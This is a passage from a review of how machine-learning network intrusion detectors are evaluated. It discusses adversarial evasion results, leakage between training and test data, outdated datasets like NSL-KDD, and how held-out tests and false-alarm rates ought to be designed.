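Enforcing the rules doesn't always change the result. Between 74% and 93% of Zaro's altered flows broke a rule linking features, so Zaro repeated the main attacks, recalculating the linked features after every step. The convolutional network's worst score rose from 90.9% to 94.3%, the transformer's fell from 94.6% to 93.2%, and the tree-based detectors' barely changed. The extra rules may have made little difference because the first version of the attacks already kept each feature within its normal range and didn't change the server's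 responses. The corrected flows still may not match any real sequence of packets.

### Leaks between training and testing

One network session can produce many nearly identical flows. A random split will probably put some of these in the training set and others in the test set, so the detector can score well by memorising the session. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each class and tested on the latest 30%, the convolutional network's detection of known attacks fell from 99.9% to 96.2%, and its score under the worst disguise fell from 90.9% to 80.3%.

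Exact copies are also common. Even in the corrected CIC-IDS2017, Zaro removed 18% of the usable flows because they were duplicates or identical flows with conflicting labels.

Some features reveal where a packet came from. *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation* (2024) describes a study that used the internet checksum, a number computed partly from the sender's and receiver's addresses. A detector could use it to recognise the attacking machine without learning anything about the attack.

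A GAN can also leak test data into the training set. If researchers train it before they set the test data aside, its synthetic records may include near-copies of test records. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues therefore say that researchers must split the data first.

### Old recordings

NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of data from a research programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) notes that the DARPA datasets are more than 25 years old and no longer recommended for testing intrusion detectors, though many recent studies still use them. NSL-KDD was the most common dataset in the review by Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues, used in 50 of the 231 experimental publications. Its predecessor, KDD Cup 99, was used 26 times, perhaps in some of the same publications.

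Mu and colleagues defend NSL-KDD as a controlled and widely used benchmark, but accept that it doesn't fully reflect encrypted traffic or today's mix of attacks. Holding out one of NSL-KDD's attack classes can show whether a method generalises from some old attacks to others, but it is weak evidence about whether the method would recognise an attack on a modern network.

### The case for the defenders

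Attackers can't alter network traffic as freely as images. They control what their own machines send and when, but not how the victim's server responds, and the altered traffic must still carry out the attack. For example, a port scan slowed to one port a day may escape detection, but it won't find much. The sharp drop in severity in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* and the near-perfect scores of Zaro's tree-based detectors both support this. Zaro suggests that the trees may rely heavily on features the attacker can't change, but hasn't checked.

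Attackers often can't see the detector either. In Zaro's results for a budget of 0.5, enough to multiply a typical feature by five, the convolutional network caught 75.8% of flows disguised with PGD on a different model. It caught only 22.0% when PGD had full access to the network itself. Querying the detector's score lowered detection slightly further, to 18.7%. However, a real attacker would seldom see such a score, and every failed attempt might raise an alarm.

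However, hiding a model from attackers does not reliably protect it. Alatawi's attacker couldn't see the target models either, but three of the eight attack methods had median success rates above 80%. Some of the disguised traffic may have been impossible to send, though.

Both arguments apply to disguised versions of known attacks and give little reason to expect protection against new classes of traffic. Someone with a new kind of attack doesn't have to keep it close to a known one or know anything about the detector. In Zaro's tests, XGBoost missed port scans that nobody had altered.

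### What a convincing test would hold out

The data to hold out depends on which kind of novelty the designer claims to handle.

| Claim | What to keep out of training and tuning |
|---|---|
| Detects new classes of attack | Every record of the class, from the GAN's data as well as the detector's |
| Resists new disguises | The whole method of disguise, including its generator and substitute model |
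| Works on other networks | All traffic from the test network |

A test of detection on new attack classes should hold out each class in turn, because any one class may closely resemble another in the training data, as DDoS did. It also needs several training runs, given how much the botnet results varied.

A good test of the detector against a new disguise would create that disguise with a different method aimed at the complete detector, because a second GAN with the same design and training data may leave the same patterns as the first. The test would also send real packets and confirm that the attack still works, instead of editing rows in a table.

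In all three cases, each session should be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies this rule to whole traffic recordings and compares the results with those from a random split to measure how much the random split inflates the scores. Where dates are available, the test traffic should also be more recent than the training traffic.

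The false-alarm rate needs to be low enough for people to handle. On a network with a million harmless connections a day, a rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms, and the 5% rate that Mu and colleagues used for their held-out class means 50,000. Scores that average over all possible thresholds can hide poor detection at low false-alarm rates. On held-out port scans, XGBoost ranked a random attack above a random harmless flow 94.9% of the time, but it caught only 10% of the scans at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

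Researchers can credit the GAN with an improvement only if they also test the same detector without it, and with a simpler remedy such as repeating the rare records. The detector would then need a long trial on a live network, and none of the 289 publications in the review reported one.
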